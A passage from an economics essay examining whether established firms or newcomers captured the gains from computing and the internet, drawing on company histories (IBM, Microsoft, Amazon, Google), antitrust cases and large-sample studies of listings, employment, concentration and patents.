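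Bresnahan and colleagues argue instead that the old and new businesses came into conflict over shared assets. One was IBM's reputation, which at first helped sell personal computers because businesses trusted the name. But mainframe customers wanted reliability and long consultation, while the new market rewarded speed and cheap parts that were good enough. When a home model, the PCjr, flopped in 1984, other divisions complained that the publicity was damaging the reputation they had spent years building. The sales force also complained, because it earned no commission when a shop sold a computer to one of its customers.

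A risk worth taking for a newcomer can be a mistake for an incumbent. Suppose that rushing out new models earns a personal computer maker 20 on average, after allowing for occasional failures. A newcomer should do it. If those failures also cost IBM 30 in lost mainframe sales, IBM should go more slowly. This differs from the replacement effect because the failures damage IBM's reputation, which would reduce mainframe sales even if no customer ever bought a personal computer instead of a mainframe. Christensen recommended putting a disruptive product in an independent unit, but IBM's separate office in Florida still shared the company's reputation. Only selling the division or making it a separate company would have ended the conflict.

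IBM's personal computer division stopped reporting directly to the chief executive in 1983 and lost control over sales to dealers in January 1985. Its products then went through IBM's usual consultations, and arrived later and at higher prices than competing machines. Compaq, a newcomer that made IBM-compatible computers, was the first to use Intel's 80386 processor. In 1987 IBM released the PS/2, whose new internal design did not accept existing expansion cards. The design pleased IBM's mainframe managers, who wanted personal computers to work with large systems, but few buyers needed that yet. The next year Compaq and eight other manufacturers agreed on their own design, which accepted the old cards.

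### How Intel and Microsoft gained control

IBM's computer was easy to imitate because IBM published its design and bought parts from other companies. Microsoft had kept the right to license its operating system to other manufacturers, and did so eagerly. By 1986 more than half of the IBM-compatible computers sold came from other companies. These computers all needed an operating system and a processor that could run the same programs, so Microsoft and Intel profited whichever manufacturer made the sale. Intel strengthened its position by ending agreements that let other companies share its designs and by releasing new processors faster. IBM and Microsoft worked together on a new operating system, OS/2, but fell out, and Microsoft's Windows became the standard in the early 1990s.

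Conflict over shared assets explains IBM's slowness after 1985 better than it explains this loss of control. IBM made its agreement with Microsoft when the Boca Raton group was most independent, and compatible machines were on sale before the group lost that independence. Bresnahan and colleagues reply that IBM had to use outside suppliers to enter in time, and that it could still have earned large profits by keeping its lead in the design of the computers themselves. They acknowledge that it is hard to know what would have happened if the group had stayed independent, or whether IBM ended its independence after a careful calculation or an internal power struggle.

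Another possibility is that IBM's managers applied ideas from the mainframe business where they no longer fitted. Langlois (1994), in *Cognition and Capabilities*, discusses theories in which success naturally produces this kind of inertia. Such habits could well have made the conflict worse, but they cannot be the whole explanation, because IBM had behaved like a newcomer only a few years before.

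### The leaders in 1965, 1985 and 2000

In 1965 IBM led the computer market by a wide margin. Usselman estimates its share of the American market, excluding personal computers, at about 85 percent from the mid-1950s to the mid-1980s, though some other estimates are closer to two thirds. In 1985 IBM still dominated mainframes and was also the largest maker of personal computers. But it was losing control of the personal computer market, and by 1988 it sold only 24.5 percent of IBM-compatible machines worldwide.

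By 2000 the suppliers of two parts, the operating system and the microprocessor, held the most valuable positions. A federal court found in 1999 that Microsoft had held more than 90 percent of the market for operating systems on Intel-compatible personal computers throughout the previous decade. Intel made 43 percent of the world's microprocessors and related chips in 1996, and its revenue in 1998 exceeded that of the next three chip makers combined. The companies' approximate year-end stock market values show how the lead changed.

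| | 1965 | 1985 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | $17 billion | $95 billion | $150 billion |
| Intel | Not yet founded | $3 billion | $200 billion |
| Microsoft | Not yet founded | Not yet listed | $230 billion |

Share prices fell fast in 2000, but the three companies were in the same order at the start of the year, when Microsoft was worth about $600 billion. IBM lost about $8 billion in 1993 but recovered, largely by selling services, so its shareholders did not lose everything to the newcomers.

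Most newcomers did much worse than Intel and Microsoft. *Creative Destruction in the PC Industry* (Bresnahan, 2004) describes several waves of creative destruction in the industry's first twenty years. In spreadsheets, for example, Lotus displaced VisiCalc, and Microsoft then displaced Lotus. Companies that assembled personal computers had trouble earning steady profits because their competitors could buy the same parts. Compaq bought DEC in 1998, and Hewlett-Packard, an electronics company founded in 1939, bought Compaq in 2002.

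## Who gained from the internet?

The internet produced some of the most successful newcomers in business history. Amazon (founded in 1994), Google (1998) and Facebook (2004) had no earlier business to protect, and by the end of 2015 investors valued the three at more than $1.1 trillion in total. But thousands of other internet start-ups disappeared, and telephone and cable companies kept control of the lines into people's homes.

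### The lines and the spare fibre

Telephone and cable companies already had wires into most American homes when the public began to use the internet. They could upgrade those wires for less than a newcomer would pay to dig up streets and lay new ones. Newcomers could enter the long-distance market more easily, because one cable between two cities could serve millions of customers. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the boom to 1997 and the bust to 2000, and judge that market forecasts had been highly inaccurate.

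The American Prospect, citing The New York Times, reported during the bust that companies had spent $35 billion in two years on 100 million miles of optical fibre and were using only 5 percent of it. Most of the excess was in the networks between major cities, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. InternetNews' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?* put the industry's debt at $650 billion. Global Crossing, founded in 1997 to lay undersea and long-distance cables, filed for bankruptcy in 2002 with debts of $12.4 billion. A Singapore company then bought 61.5 percent of the reorganised business for $250 million.

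Such losses made capacity cheap for everyone else. Suppose a network costs $1,000 million to build and must earn $100 million a year to give its investors a 10 percent return. If a glut cuts its earnings to $20 million a year, they cannot recover their money. But a buyer who pays $150 million for the network in bankruptcy earns about 13 percent a year and can keep selling capacity at the low price.

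Internet companies were among the main users of this capacity. Google acquired unused fibre to connect its data centres, and cheap bandwidth helped YouTube, founded in 2005, to offer free video. Indian companies used undersea cables to sell software and call-centre services abroad. Incumbents benefited too. In 2006 Verizon, a regional telephone company, paid about $8.5 billion for the reorganised WorldCom, which investors had once valued at more than $150 billion.

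### The dot-com shakeout

Dot-coms, companies that did business only through a website, could reach customers nationwide without paying for shops. *Technological Innovation and Market Turbulence* (Wang, 2006) cites a count of 7,000 to 10,000 dot-coms that raised outside money in the late 1990s. Nearly 5,000 of them had disappeared by spring 2003, and an index of internet shares fell 93 percent from its peak.

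Owners sold at least 3,892 of those companies, while 962 shut down or went bankrupt. *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?* (Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller, 2006) followed 788 internet companies that had sent business plans to one venture capital firm and had launched a product. It counted an acquired company as a survivor if the buyer kept its service running, and found that 48 percent survived through 2004. After 1999, about 14 percent disappeared in an average year, close to the 15 percent among car makers between 1900 and 1909. But a company could count as a survivor just by keeping its website going, even if it never repaid its investors.

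Many investors believed that an internet company should "get big fast", accepting large losses to win customers before its rivals did. Goldfarb and colleagues found no relationship between the money a company raised and its chance of survival. This counts against the strategy, since the most promising companies should have found it easiest to raise money. They also cite an estimate that each dollar of venture capital invested in dot-coms between 1995 and 2000 was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001. Almost all of the gain came from a handful of companies that had received their money by 1997.

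Online shopping kept growing while dot-coms disappeared. Wang explains this by arguing that a website and a shop are worth more together than apart. In his model, newcomers enter quickly because a website is cheap. Established firms gradually learn to run websites too, and as they succeed, prices fall until some website-only firms can no longer stay in business. Dot-coms' share of online retail sales fell from 50 percent in 1999 to 25 percent in 2003. The number of online-only banks fell from around 50 in 2000 to fewer than 30 in 2003. Radio had followed a similar course after the Second World War, when both new and established stations tried FM. By the early 1950s, the established AM stations owned more than 90 percent of FM stations.

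Wang also compared the 400 largest online retailers of 2004. In 10 of 14 product categories, retailers with shops or catalogues sold more online on average than dot-coms, although the difference was statistically clear in only six. Dot-coms tended to do better in categories such as books and jewellery. Wang suggests that a shop adds less for these goods because they are standard and easy to post.

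Wang wrongly assumed that the industry had settled down by 2004. Amazon sold $6.9 billion of goods that year, while Sears sold $1.7 billion online and Walmart $0.78 billion. Sears went bankrupt in 2018, and Amazon's revenue reached $638 billion in 2024. His model has many competing firms, none large enough to affect prices, so it cannot produce a company like Amazon. The typical dot-com did lose to established retailers, but Amazon outgrew almost all of them.

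### Shops and newspapers

Walmart was slow to sell online but had the money to catch up. It bought the online retailer Jet.com for $3.3 billion in 2016 and used its thousands of stores as collection points and local warehouses. The stores remained useful as shopping moved online, much as gas companies' pipes remained useful for cooking and heating. Walmart's annual revenue was still higher than Amazon's in 2024.

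Newspapers' presses and delivery vans lost their value much faster. A local paper could charge high prices for classified advertisements for jobs, homes and cars because it reached most households in its town. A searchable website could reach the same people at almost no cost. Craigslist, which began as an email list in San Francisco in 1995, charged for only a few kinds of advertisement. American newspapers' revenue from classified advertising fell from $19.6 billion in 2000 to about $6 billion in 2009, though a deep recession explains part of the fall.

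Much of the revenue that newspapers lost became savings for advertisers instead of profit for a newcomer. The economists Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu estimated that Craigslist saved advertisers about $5 billion between 2000 and 2007. Some newspaper groups also invested in the new market. Several jointly owned Cars.com, and in 2014 Gannett bought out its partners at a price that valued the business at about $2.5 billion. The owners recovered some of what they had lost, but local papers still had far less money to pay reporters.

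### Netscape and the case against Microsoft

Microsoft had more to protect than any newspaper did. Netscape, founded in 1994, made the leading web browser. Because the browser ran on many operating systems, programmers might one day write software for it instead of for Windows, which would give customers less reason to buy Windows.

Microsoft had paid little attention to the internet until May 1995, when Bill Gates told his managers in a memo to give it the highest priority. The company released a browser, Internet Explorer, that August. It gave the browser away, built it into Windows and pressed computer makers and internet providers not to promote Netscape's. Netscape had most of the browser market in 1996 but less than half by the end of 1998, when AOL agreed to buy it for $4.2 billion in shares. Gilbert and Newbery's argument about pre-emption fits this contest. Internet Explorer earned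 almost nothing directly, but Microsoft could justify spending more on it than Netscape could ever earn from a browser, because it was protecting Windows.

The Justice Department and 20 states sued Microsoft in May 1998. A judge ordered the company's break-up in 2000. In June 2001 an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, but it threw out the break-up order. The government settled that November. Microsoft had to let computer makers install and display competing software without punishing them, and to publish technical information that other companies' programs needed to work with Windows.

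The settlement came too late for Netscape, and within two years Internet Explorer had more than 90 percent of the browser market. The case may have helped Google more. Most people reached Google through Microsoft's browser, and some observers think fear of another lawsuit kept Microsoft from blocking or hindering Google. That is hard to test, and Google might have succeeded without the case, since most people used it even though Microsoft made its own search engine the default in Internet Explorer.

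### Smartphones and cloud computing

Bresnahan and Yin argued in 2010 that Microsoft's hold on personal computers had become a bottleneck like IBM's hold on mainframes. They expected a challenge to come indirectly, from companies selling new devices and services to consumers, though not necessarily soon. Smartphones partly confirmed this forecast. People now use phones for much of what they once did on a personal computer, but most office computers still run Windows.

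In 2007 Nokia sold about half of the world's smartphones. BlackBerry's phones, with their small keyboards, were popular for business email. Apple's iPhone was more like a pocket computer, and from 2008 its App Store let outside programmers sell software for it. Google bought a start-up called Android in 2005 and gave phone makers its operating system free, because Google would earn money when people searched on their phones. This let Samsung and other manufacturers sell phones with thousands of apps without developing an operating system. By 2013 Nokia's share was about 3 percent. Microsoft bought Nokia's phone business the following year and soon wrote off $7.6 billion, roughly the whole cost of the purchase.

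Apple and Google were diversifying entrants, since Apple came from computers and Google from search. Amazon was another when it entered cloud computing, the business of renting out computers over the internet, in 2006. The economics of cloud computing resemble those of Samuel Insull's power stations, because customers who need capacity at different times can share it. Suppose a toy shop needs 100 computers in December, a tax adviser needs 100 in April, and each needs 20 in other months. They need 200 computers if each buys its own, but only 120 if they share. In 2024 cloud computing brought in 17 percent of Amazon's revenue and 58 percent of its operating profit.

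Microsoft did better in the cloud than in phones. Renting out computers threatened its sales of software for companies' own machines, so the replacement effect gave it a reason to wait. But it already had contracts and sales staff at most large companies, and those customers wanted to keep using its software. Its cloud service, Azure, had revenue of more than $75 billion in the year to June 2025. Hewlett-Packard, a leading server maker, closed its public cloud service in 2016.

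Approximate stock market values show how far the newcomers had come by 2015.

| | End of 2000 | End of 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | $5 billion | $585 billion |
| Google (Alphabet) | Not yet listed | $530 billion |
| Microsoft | $230 billion | $440 billion |
| Amazon | $6 billion | $320 billion |
| Facebook | Not yet founded | $300 billion |
| Walmart | $240 billion | $195 billion |
| Nokia | $205 billion | $28 billion |

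### Why these winners lasted

A product has network effects if it becomes more useful to each person as more people use it. A newcomer competing with such a product can fail even if its own product is better. Suppose someone has 50 friends on an old social network and values each friend's presence at 1. A new network has features worth 20 more. Someone who moves alone gains 20 and loses 50. Moving is worthwhile only after more than 15 of the friends have moved, because with 16 there, the new network is worth 20 + 16 = 36 and the old one 34.

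App stores and Amazon's marketplace have a network effect, because more sellers attract more buyers, who in turn attract more sellers. Google's search engine relied more on scale. Searchers gain little directly from others using the same search engine, which partly explains how Google could overtake AltaVista, HotBot and Lycos with better results. Once Google was large, it could spread the cost of indexing the web over billions of searches and learn from what people clicked. More users also attracted more advertisers, who bid against each other for space.

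Investors in the late 1990s applied the idea of network effects much too widely. strategy+business' *Lessons of the Last Bubble* describes the belief that network effects made it critical to move first on the internet. But dog food does not become more useful when other people order it from the same website, and Pets.com closed in November 2000, nine months after going public.

Real network effects do not always last either. The media company News Corporation bought the leading social network, MySpace, for $580 million in 2005 and sold it for about $35 million in 2011, after most MySpace users had left for Facebook. People can also belong to several networks at once. In the example, someone who can easily use both does not need to wait for 16 friends to move, so a newcomer can grow alongside the leader.

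Instagram was growing this way when Facebook bought it for about $1 billion in 2012. It had 13 employees and no revenue. By 2021 its revenue was $32.4 billion, more than a quarter of its parent company's total. Google bought YouTube for $1.65 billion in 2006, when Google's own video service was struggling, and YouTube's advertising revenue reached $36 billion in 2024. The buyers kept both services running and invested heavily in them, so these were not killer acquisitions. The purchases brought in new users and prevented competitors from acquiring promising networks. How much the buyers added is uncertain. Instagram gained Facebook's system for selling advertisements, but it might have built a good one on its own or sold itself to another company.

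### The antitrust cases

American authorities have sued Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta (Facebook's parent company) for illegally protecting their positions. By September 2026 the government had tried and failed three times to break up large technology companies, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

A judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and in browsers. Google paid Apple $20 billion in 2022 alone, so Apple captured some of the gains from search. In 2025 the judge banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, in part because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search, and he allowed the payments to continue. Both sides appealed. The government wants the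 court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026).

The other Google case concerns online advertising. Google owns both the software that many websites use to manage their advertising space and an exchange where advertisers bid for that space. A different judge found in 2025 that Google had illegally tied the two together. In September 2026 she declined to break up the business, but ordered Google's exchange to also send bids to competing software. The Department of Justice (2026) described this as substantial relief. Vaheesan (2026), whose institute had filed briefs supporting the government, argued in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that the judges in both cases had left Google with its competitive weapons. The order gives websites less reason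 to stay with Google's software, since they can leave it and still receive bids from Google's exchange. But Google still owns both businesses, and competitors depend on it to carry out the order fairly.

In November 2025, Meta defeated a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lawsuit that sought to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The judge found that Meta did not currently have a monopoly, given competition from TikTok and YouTube. The FTC appealed. In response, Meta told the appeals court that friends' posts make up less than 15 percent of Facebook's feed and 5 percent of Instagram's, according to MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026). Meta has an obvious interest in that argument, but if it is right, the network effect among friends protects the company less than it once did, because a newcomer such as TikTok can attract people with videos made by strangers.

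The remaining two cases have not reached trial. Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, reports that a judge will hear the FTC's case against Amazon from March 29, 2027. The FTC and the states suing with it claim that Amazon discouraged sellers from offering lower prices elsewhere, costing American consumers more than $11 billion a year. Amazon defends its pricing rules as a matter of customer trust. The Justice Department sued Apple in 2024 over its control of the iPhone. Claims Journal's *Apple in Early Settlement Talks With DOJ Over Antitrust Case* (2026) reported in July that the two were discussing a settlement. They were still considering one in October, when AppleInsider's *Vocal developers dismayed at DOJ considering antitrust settlement with Apple* (2026) reported that Epic Games objected, fearing that a deal would not change how Apple runs its App Store.

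## What do data on large numbers of firms show?

The companies people remember from electrification, computing and the internet are mostly winners, so they are poor evidence of how often newcomers succeed. Economists can avoid this problem by following every listed company, or every private employer, for several decades. Studies of stock market records suggest that general purpose technologies bring in new firms that go on to lead, while studies of employment records suggest that established firms produce most of the growth. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from how each study defines a new firm.

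### New listings and younger leaders

Jovanovic and Rousseau expected newcomers to do well in the eras of electricity and information technology, because newcomers have no money sunk in old equipment and can organise themselves more freely. They used newspapers to extend the standard database of American share prices from its 1925 start back to 1885, which gave them 25,319 companies.

For each year, one study divided the value of companies that had just joined a stock exchange by the value of the whole market. This share surged between 1895 and 1929 and again after 1977, close to the study's dates for the electrification and computer eras. To check whether investment had simply risen everywhere, the study compared the new-listing share with new investment as a share of the country's capital. During electrification, the new-listing share was higher, and the gap was widest in the early years,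 when changing over should have cost established firms the most. During the computer era, the new-listing share was lower for most of the period, though it rose quickly towards the end.

The growth of the stock market complicates these comparisons. In *Technology and the Stock Market*, Jovanovic (2000) calculated that the market's value rose about twelvefold relative to national output over 113 years. While the market was small, a few large listings could make up a big share of it. Jovanovic and Rousseau therefore also divided the value of new listings by total investment, a ratio that tends to rise as the stock market grows. From both measures, they concluded that new firms invested relatively more in the two eras.

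Jovanovic and Rousseau also tracked the average age of the leading companies, which they defined as the most valuable companies whose combined value reached 5 percent of GDP. If no leader were displaced, that average would rise by one year every year, as it did for about two decades after the Great Depression. They report that it was flat or falling in both eras, so younger companies must have been replacing older ones. But they also report that, when age is measured from incorporation, older companies were replacing the leaders in the first 30 years of their data, which cover more than half of the electrical era.

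The 5 percent group can also be as small as a single firm. Microsoft alone was worth more than 5 percent of GDP in 1999, and when its shares fell in 2000, General Electric took its place. This raised the leaders' average age since incorporation from about 18 years to about 108, without any return to an older technology. A wider group, worth 10 percent of GDP, shows the pattern more clearly.

### How long companies wait to list

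Companies that listed on a stock exchange near the start of the electrical era or late in the computer era were younger when they listed than those that listed in between. General Motors listed nine years after its founding and Amazon three, but Pfizer, founded in 1849, took 95. Jovanovic and Rousseau argued in *Why Wait?* that the new technologies were too valuable to keep off the market for long.

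The pattern doesn't hold for all of electrification. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2007), in *IPOs in the 20s*, pointed out that the age at which companies listed rose during the 1920s, at the height of the electrical boom, and kept rising until the 1950s. Their new model to explain this reverses the logic of the old one.

In the old model, a year of preparation helps a company avoid mistakes. Suppose this is worth 5 for any project, and that a year's delay costs 3 in lost earnings for an ordinary project and 8 for an excellent one. The ordinary project should wait, and the excellent one should go ahead. In the new model, preparation multiplies the value of the idea. Suppose a year of it costs 6 and raises the company's value by 10 percent, while interest is 5 percent. For a company worth 100, waiting a year adds 10 but costs 5 in interest and 6 in preparation, so it should list now. For a company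 worth 200, waiting adds 20 and costs 10 in interest and the same 6 in preparation, so it should wait.

Better technology therefore shortens the wait before listing in one model and lengthens it in the other. Jovanovic and Rousseau call their later explanations speculative and say the growth of venture capital may also have shortened waits since the 1970s. So a quick listing is weak evidence that a company has unusually good technology.

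### Where the pattern breaks down

If a technology brings in newcomers, the industries that use it most should have the most new listings. Jovanovic and Rousseau tested this for electricity in 15 manufacturing industries and for computers in a wider set of industries. In both cases, industries that used the technology more tended to have more new listings, but neither relationship was statistically significant. Use of electricity explained 3 percent of the differences in new listings between industries, and use of computers explained 1 percent.

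Jovanovic and Rousseau also compared the total value of the smallest fifth of listed companies with that of the largest fifth, since young companies tend to be small. Over the long run, the value of the small companies rose relative to that of the large ones by about 7.5 percent a year, but no faster in the two eras than at other times. In the early 1970s, when a new era was beginning, it fell relative to that of the large ones. The researchers call this puzzling.

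In their most direct test, they examined whether share prices rose less at companies that had been listed longer, especially in sectors that later used computers heavily. The result depends on the period studied.

| Period | Companies | Older companies in computer-using sectors | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–75 | 2,218 | Did better | Yes |
| 1971–80 | 1,814 | Did better | No |
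| 1971–85 | 1,367 | Did slightly worse | No |
| 1971–90 | 981 | Did worse | Yes |
| 1971–95 | 843 | Did worse | Borderline |

When older companies' shares did do worse, the gap was modest. In a sector where computers and software made up a tenth of the capital, the estimates imply that by 1990 a company's share price had done about 9 percent worse than that of a company listed ten years later. The test covers only companies with a share price at both the start and end of the period, so it leaves out those that failed or were sold. The new technology may have hurt those companies most, in which case the true gap was larger.

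For electrification, Jovanovic and Rousseau found no significant effect of age among the 56 companies with continuous prices from 1894 to 1899. With so few companies, they could easily have missed a real effect.

Jovanovic and Rousseau describe the evidence that young firms do better as "mixed, but positive overall", which is a little generous. Their best evidence is that newcomers surged in two periods, but much else changed then, including how companies raised money. The comparison between industries could have isolated the technology's effect, but it showed almost none.

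### When is a new listing a new firm?

Companies' ages when they listed suggest that stock market listings are a much better guide to newcomers in the computer era than in the electrical era. Procter & Gamble began making soap and candles in 1837 and listed in 1929, so it counts as part of the electrical surge even though it was 92 years old. Jovanovic and Rousseau give dates for ten companies that listed between 1892 and 1929. Their average age at listing was 38, and only three were under 20. The five computer and internet companies on the same list were between 3 and 11 years old. The list is made up of well-known companies and is not a random sample.

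A new listing may also be a merger of old companies. The economic historian Naomi Lamoreaux counted more than 1,800 American manufacturers that disappeared into mergers between 1895 and 1904, near the start of the electrical surge. U.S. Steel, the largest of the new companies, began in 1901 by combining Carnegie Steel with several competitors. Its mills and most of its managers were already in the steel business when it listed. General Electric was 14 years old when it listed in 1892 if one counts from Edison's first lighting company, or brand new if one counts from the merger that formed it.

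In *Why Wait?*, Jovanovic and Rousseau adjusted for 5,422 mergers, all between companies that were already listed, so their adjustment cannot identify a new listing formed from private companies.

Some companies look like newcomers only because of when the database added them. It added companies on the American Stock Exchange in 1962 and those on Nasdaq in 1972, and each appears as new in that year, however long its shares had already traded. Jovanovic and Rousseau corrected for this by spreading the companies over earlier years, based on the typical wait before listing among companies that listed later. They could find founding dates for 41 of the 112 companies that listed in the 1890s and for only 262 of the 4,517 that joined the database in the 1970s.

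They also broke down the stock market's 1998 value by the year each company had listed. Companies that listed in the electrical era were worth far more than their share of past investment would suggest, while those from the computer era were not. This shows how durable some early leaders were, but not how much they earned from electricity. By 1998, for example, much of General Electric's profit came from jet engines and finance.

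### The fall in share prices in the 1970s

A new technology can reduce the value of established firms long before newcomers arrive. The total value of American shares fell from more than 100 percent of GDP in 1972 to 45 percent by 1974, and stayed near that level for a decade. Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001), in *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, attributed the fall to computers. They argued that listed companies were not ready to use the technology, that new firms would bring it in after the mid-1980s, and that investors expected this.

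Suppose the listed companies earn 10 a year and investors expect this to last forever. At an interest rate of 5 percent, the companies are worth 200. Then investors learn that, from the eleventh year onwards, newcomers will take half the profit. The listed companies are now worth about 139, a fall of almost a third, although their profits haven't changed yet. Investors can't make up the loss by buying shares in the newcomers, because those companies don't exist yet. When the newcomers list, the market's total value rises again. In the actual stock market, total value had risen to more than twice GDP by 2000.

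Share prices fell further in the sectors that later invested most in information technology, which supports this explanation. The price of oil also rose sharply in 1973, but Hobijn and Jovanovic argued that their theory could explain some facts that oil prices, greater volatility and speculative bubbles could not. They had to assume that investors anticipated the computer revolution by early 1973, little more than a year after Intel began selling its first microprocessor. They also assumed that the threat of takeover was too weak to make many inefficient companies modernise before the mid-1980s.

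Electrification brought no comparable crash. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that investors may have learned about electricity's potential more gradually, or that the stock market of the 1890s, which consisted largely of railways, was a poor guide to the economy.

If Hobijn and Jovanovic are right, the fall measures how much investors expected established firms to lose, which may not equal what newcomers gain. The companies in the example would lose just as much value if competition halved their profit and customers benefited through lower prices.

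### How much growth comes from established firms?

Employment records cover far more firms than stock market data do. In *How Destructive is Innovation?*, Garcia-Macia, Hsieh and Klenow (2019) used US Census Bureau data on nearly all private nonfarm businesses from 1983 to 2013. The data include each firm's jobs but not its products, so the researchers had to infer where growth came from.

A firm that takes over a competitor's market usually gains many jobs at once, and the competitor loses them, while a firm that improves its own product usually grows only slightly. Garcia-Macia and colleagues built a model in which firms can do either or create a new kind of product. They found the rates of each activity that best matched the actual pattern of job gains, job losses and closures. The table gives their estimates of each activity's share of productivity growth.

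| | 1983–1993 | 1993–2003 | 2003–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established firms improve their own products | 59% | 64% | 73% |
| Established firms displace other firms' products | 8% | 14% | 7% |
| New firms displace other firms' products | 19% | 14% | 16% |
| New firms create new kinds of product | 13% | 9% | 5% |

Established firms produced about 68 percent of growth in the first decade and 79 percent in the last. Meanwhile, new firms' share of employment fell by 8 percentage points, to about 15 percent.

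Firm closures are one clue that displacement is not the main source of growth. In a version of the model where firms grow only by displacing each other's products, a large firm closes only if it loses many products at once. Large firms in the data were about 16 times the size of small ones, so they should almost never have closed. But about 6 percent closed each year, compared with 8 percent of small firms.

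The shares are much less certain than the table suggests. Jobs are an imperfect sign of innovation, because a firm that automates may sell more while employing fewer people. When Garcia-Macia and colleagues adjusted their figures using productivity data from manufacturing, the share of growth in the last decade that came from displacement by new and established firms rose from 23 percent to 49 percent. The share that came from established firms improving their own products fell from 73 percent to 41 percent.

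The definition of an established firm matters even more. Garcia-Macia and colleagues count a firm as new for only five years, so Amazon, founded in 1994, became established in 1999 and Google in 2003, both before most of their growth. They also date a firm from the oldest site it owns, so a start-up that buys a twenty-year-old factory counts as twenty years old. The study is good evidence that growth comes mainly from firms that have survived their first few years, but it does not show that firms that led before computers produced most of the growth in the computer era.

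### A century of concentration

Large companies have become steadily more important in the American economy. In *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024) used tax statistics from 1918 to 2018 that group companies by size. The largest 1 percent of corporations held 70 percent of corporate assets in the early 1930s and 97 percent by 2018. The share of the largest 0.1 percent rose from 47 to 88 percent.

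The increase was stronger in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s and in services, shops and wholesale trade afterwards. In a 2021 draft, Kwon and colleagues reported that the timing and size of the increase in each industry closely matched that industry's investment in research and information technology. New technology may benefit firms large enough to spread its cost over many sales. Causation could also run the other way, since large firms can afford more research.

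These figures cannot show whether the large firms are old or new, because the tax authorities keep information on individual companies confidential. Suppose the ten largest companies own 40 percent of an industry's assets in one decade and 60 percent in a later one. The figures would be identical whether the same ten companies led in both decades or all ten of the later leaders started in between.

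Greater concentration doesn't necessarily mean higher profits. Kwon and colleagues found no long-run trend in corporate profits as a share of sales. They also note that concentration can rise nationally while falling locally, for instance when a national chain opens in a town that had only one shop.

### Large firms and novel patents

Patents are one way to see whether the largest firms are still trying new things. In *Mega Firms and New Technological Trajectories in the U.S.*, Choi, Braguinsky and colleagues (2025) studied the 50 listed American companies with the highest sales each year. They called a patent novel if it was the first to combine two of the patent system's more than 7,000 technical groups. For example, Nike applied in 2006 for a patent that combined wireless transmission with shoes and clothing so that athletes could monitor their own performance.

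The top 50's share of novel patents fell from 16 percent in 1980 to 9 percent in 2001, then rose to 18 percent in 2016. Their novel patents also became more influential. Before 2001, other patents reused the top 50's new combinations slightly less often than other firms' combinations, but afterwards about 13 percent more often. Choi and colleagues link the recovery to larger cash reserves, which can pay for risky research, and to teams of inventors with a wider range of expertise. Both changed at about the time of the recovery, but this does not prove that either caused it.

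The recovery could have come from old leaders learning to innovate again or from innovative newcomers joining the top 50. Choi and colleagues split the yearly changes in the number of novel patents into changes from companies that stayed in the group and changes from companies joining or leaving it. Companies that stayed accounted for 74 percent of the variation and turnover for 26 percent. Around 2000, the companies that joined filed far fewer novel patents than the ones they replaced.

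But this method credits newcomers only in the year they join. Suppose a young company enters the top 50 with 20 novel patents a year, replaces one that filed 10, and raises its own annual total to 100 over the next eight years. The method attributes an increase of 10 to turnover and 80 to companies that stayed, although the newcomer was responsible for all of it. Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, were in the top 50 by 2016, and Choi and colleagues use patents from both as examples of novel combinations. According to NBER's *The Role of Mega Firms in Patenting and Follow-On Innovation* (2023), a summary of an earlier version of the study, many of the firms that rose into the top 50 after 2007 had been start-ups backed by venture capital and had filed unusually influential patents. Recent newcomers therefore probably contributed to the recovery, but the study doesn't establish how much.

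A larger share of novel patents also doesn't necessarily mean a larger share of profits. Choi and colleagues found that the stock market valued novel patents only about 2 percent more highly than others. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared patents from the same technical group and year.

### How the findings fit together

These findings can all be true at once because a successful newcomer, such as Amazon, can provide evidence for newcomers in one dataset and for incumbents in three others. When Amazon listed in 1997, it was one of the young companies behind Jovanovic and Rousseau's second surge. Garcia-Macia and colleagues' method attributes its growth from 1999 onward to an established firm. As it became one of the country's largest companies, it added to the concentration that Kwon and colleagues measured. By 2016 its inventions were helping to raise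 the top 50's share of novel patents.

The datasets also cover very different numbers of firms. Jovanovic and Rousseau's records contain 6,930 new listings in the 1990s, when the United States had nearly 5 million private firms with employees. Stock exchanges attract the few young companies that already look likely to become large. New firms as a whole could therefore employ a shrinking share of workers while a handful of them grew into market leaders.

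Evidence that newcomers can reach the top is fairly good for the computer era but weaker for electrification, when many apparent newcomers were old companies or had been formed by mergers. Neither era offers good evidence that a typical newcomer has an advantage over a typical incumbent.

None of these studies separates newcomers from diversifying entrants. Apple's move into phones did not count as a new listing, and any phone business it took from Motorola or Palm would appear in employment data as one established firm displacing another.

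## How much went to customers, workers and nations rather than producers?

Incumbents and newcomers compete for only part of the value of a new technology. In the warehouse robot example, the warehouses kept about three quarters of the yearly gain, regardless of which equipment maker is considered the winner. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated the same split for the whole American economy and concluded that innovators kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations.

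### Nordhaus's 2 percent

In Nordhaus's model, an innovation lowers the cost of making something. The innovator would keep the whole saving as profit if it went on charging the old price, but competition forces it to cut the price. Nordhaus estimated that innovators initially keep about 7 percent of the saving, and judged that this profit shrinks by about 20 percent a year as others imitate the innovation.

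Suppose an innovation saves 100 a year forever. The innovator earns 7 in the first year, 5.6 in the second and 4.5 in the third, and about 35 in total. Customers get 93 in the first year and eventually nearly 100 a year. Economists value future money less than money today. At a discount rate of 9 percent a year, the innovator's profits are worth about 24 today and the whole saving about 1,111. The innovator's share is then 2.2 percent, the figure Nordhaus reported.

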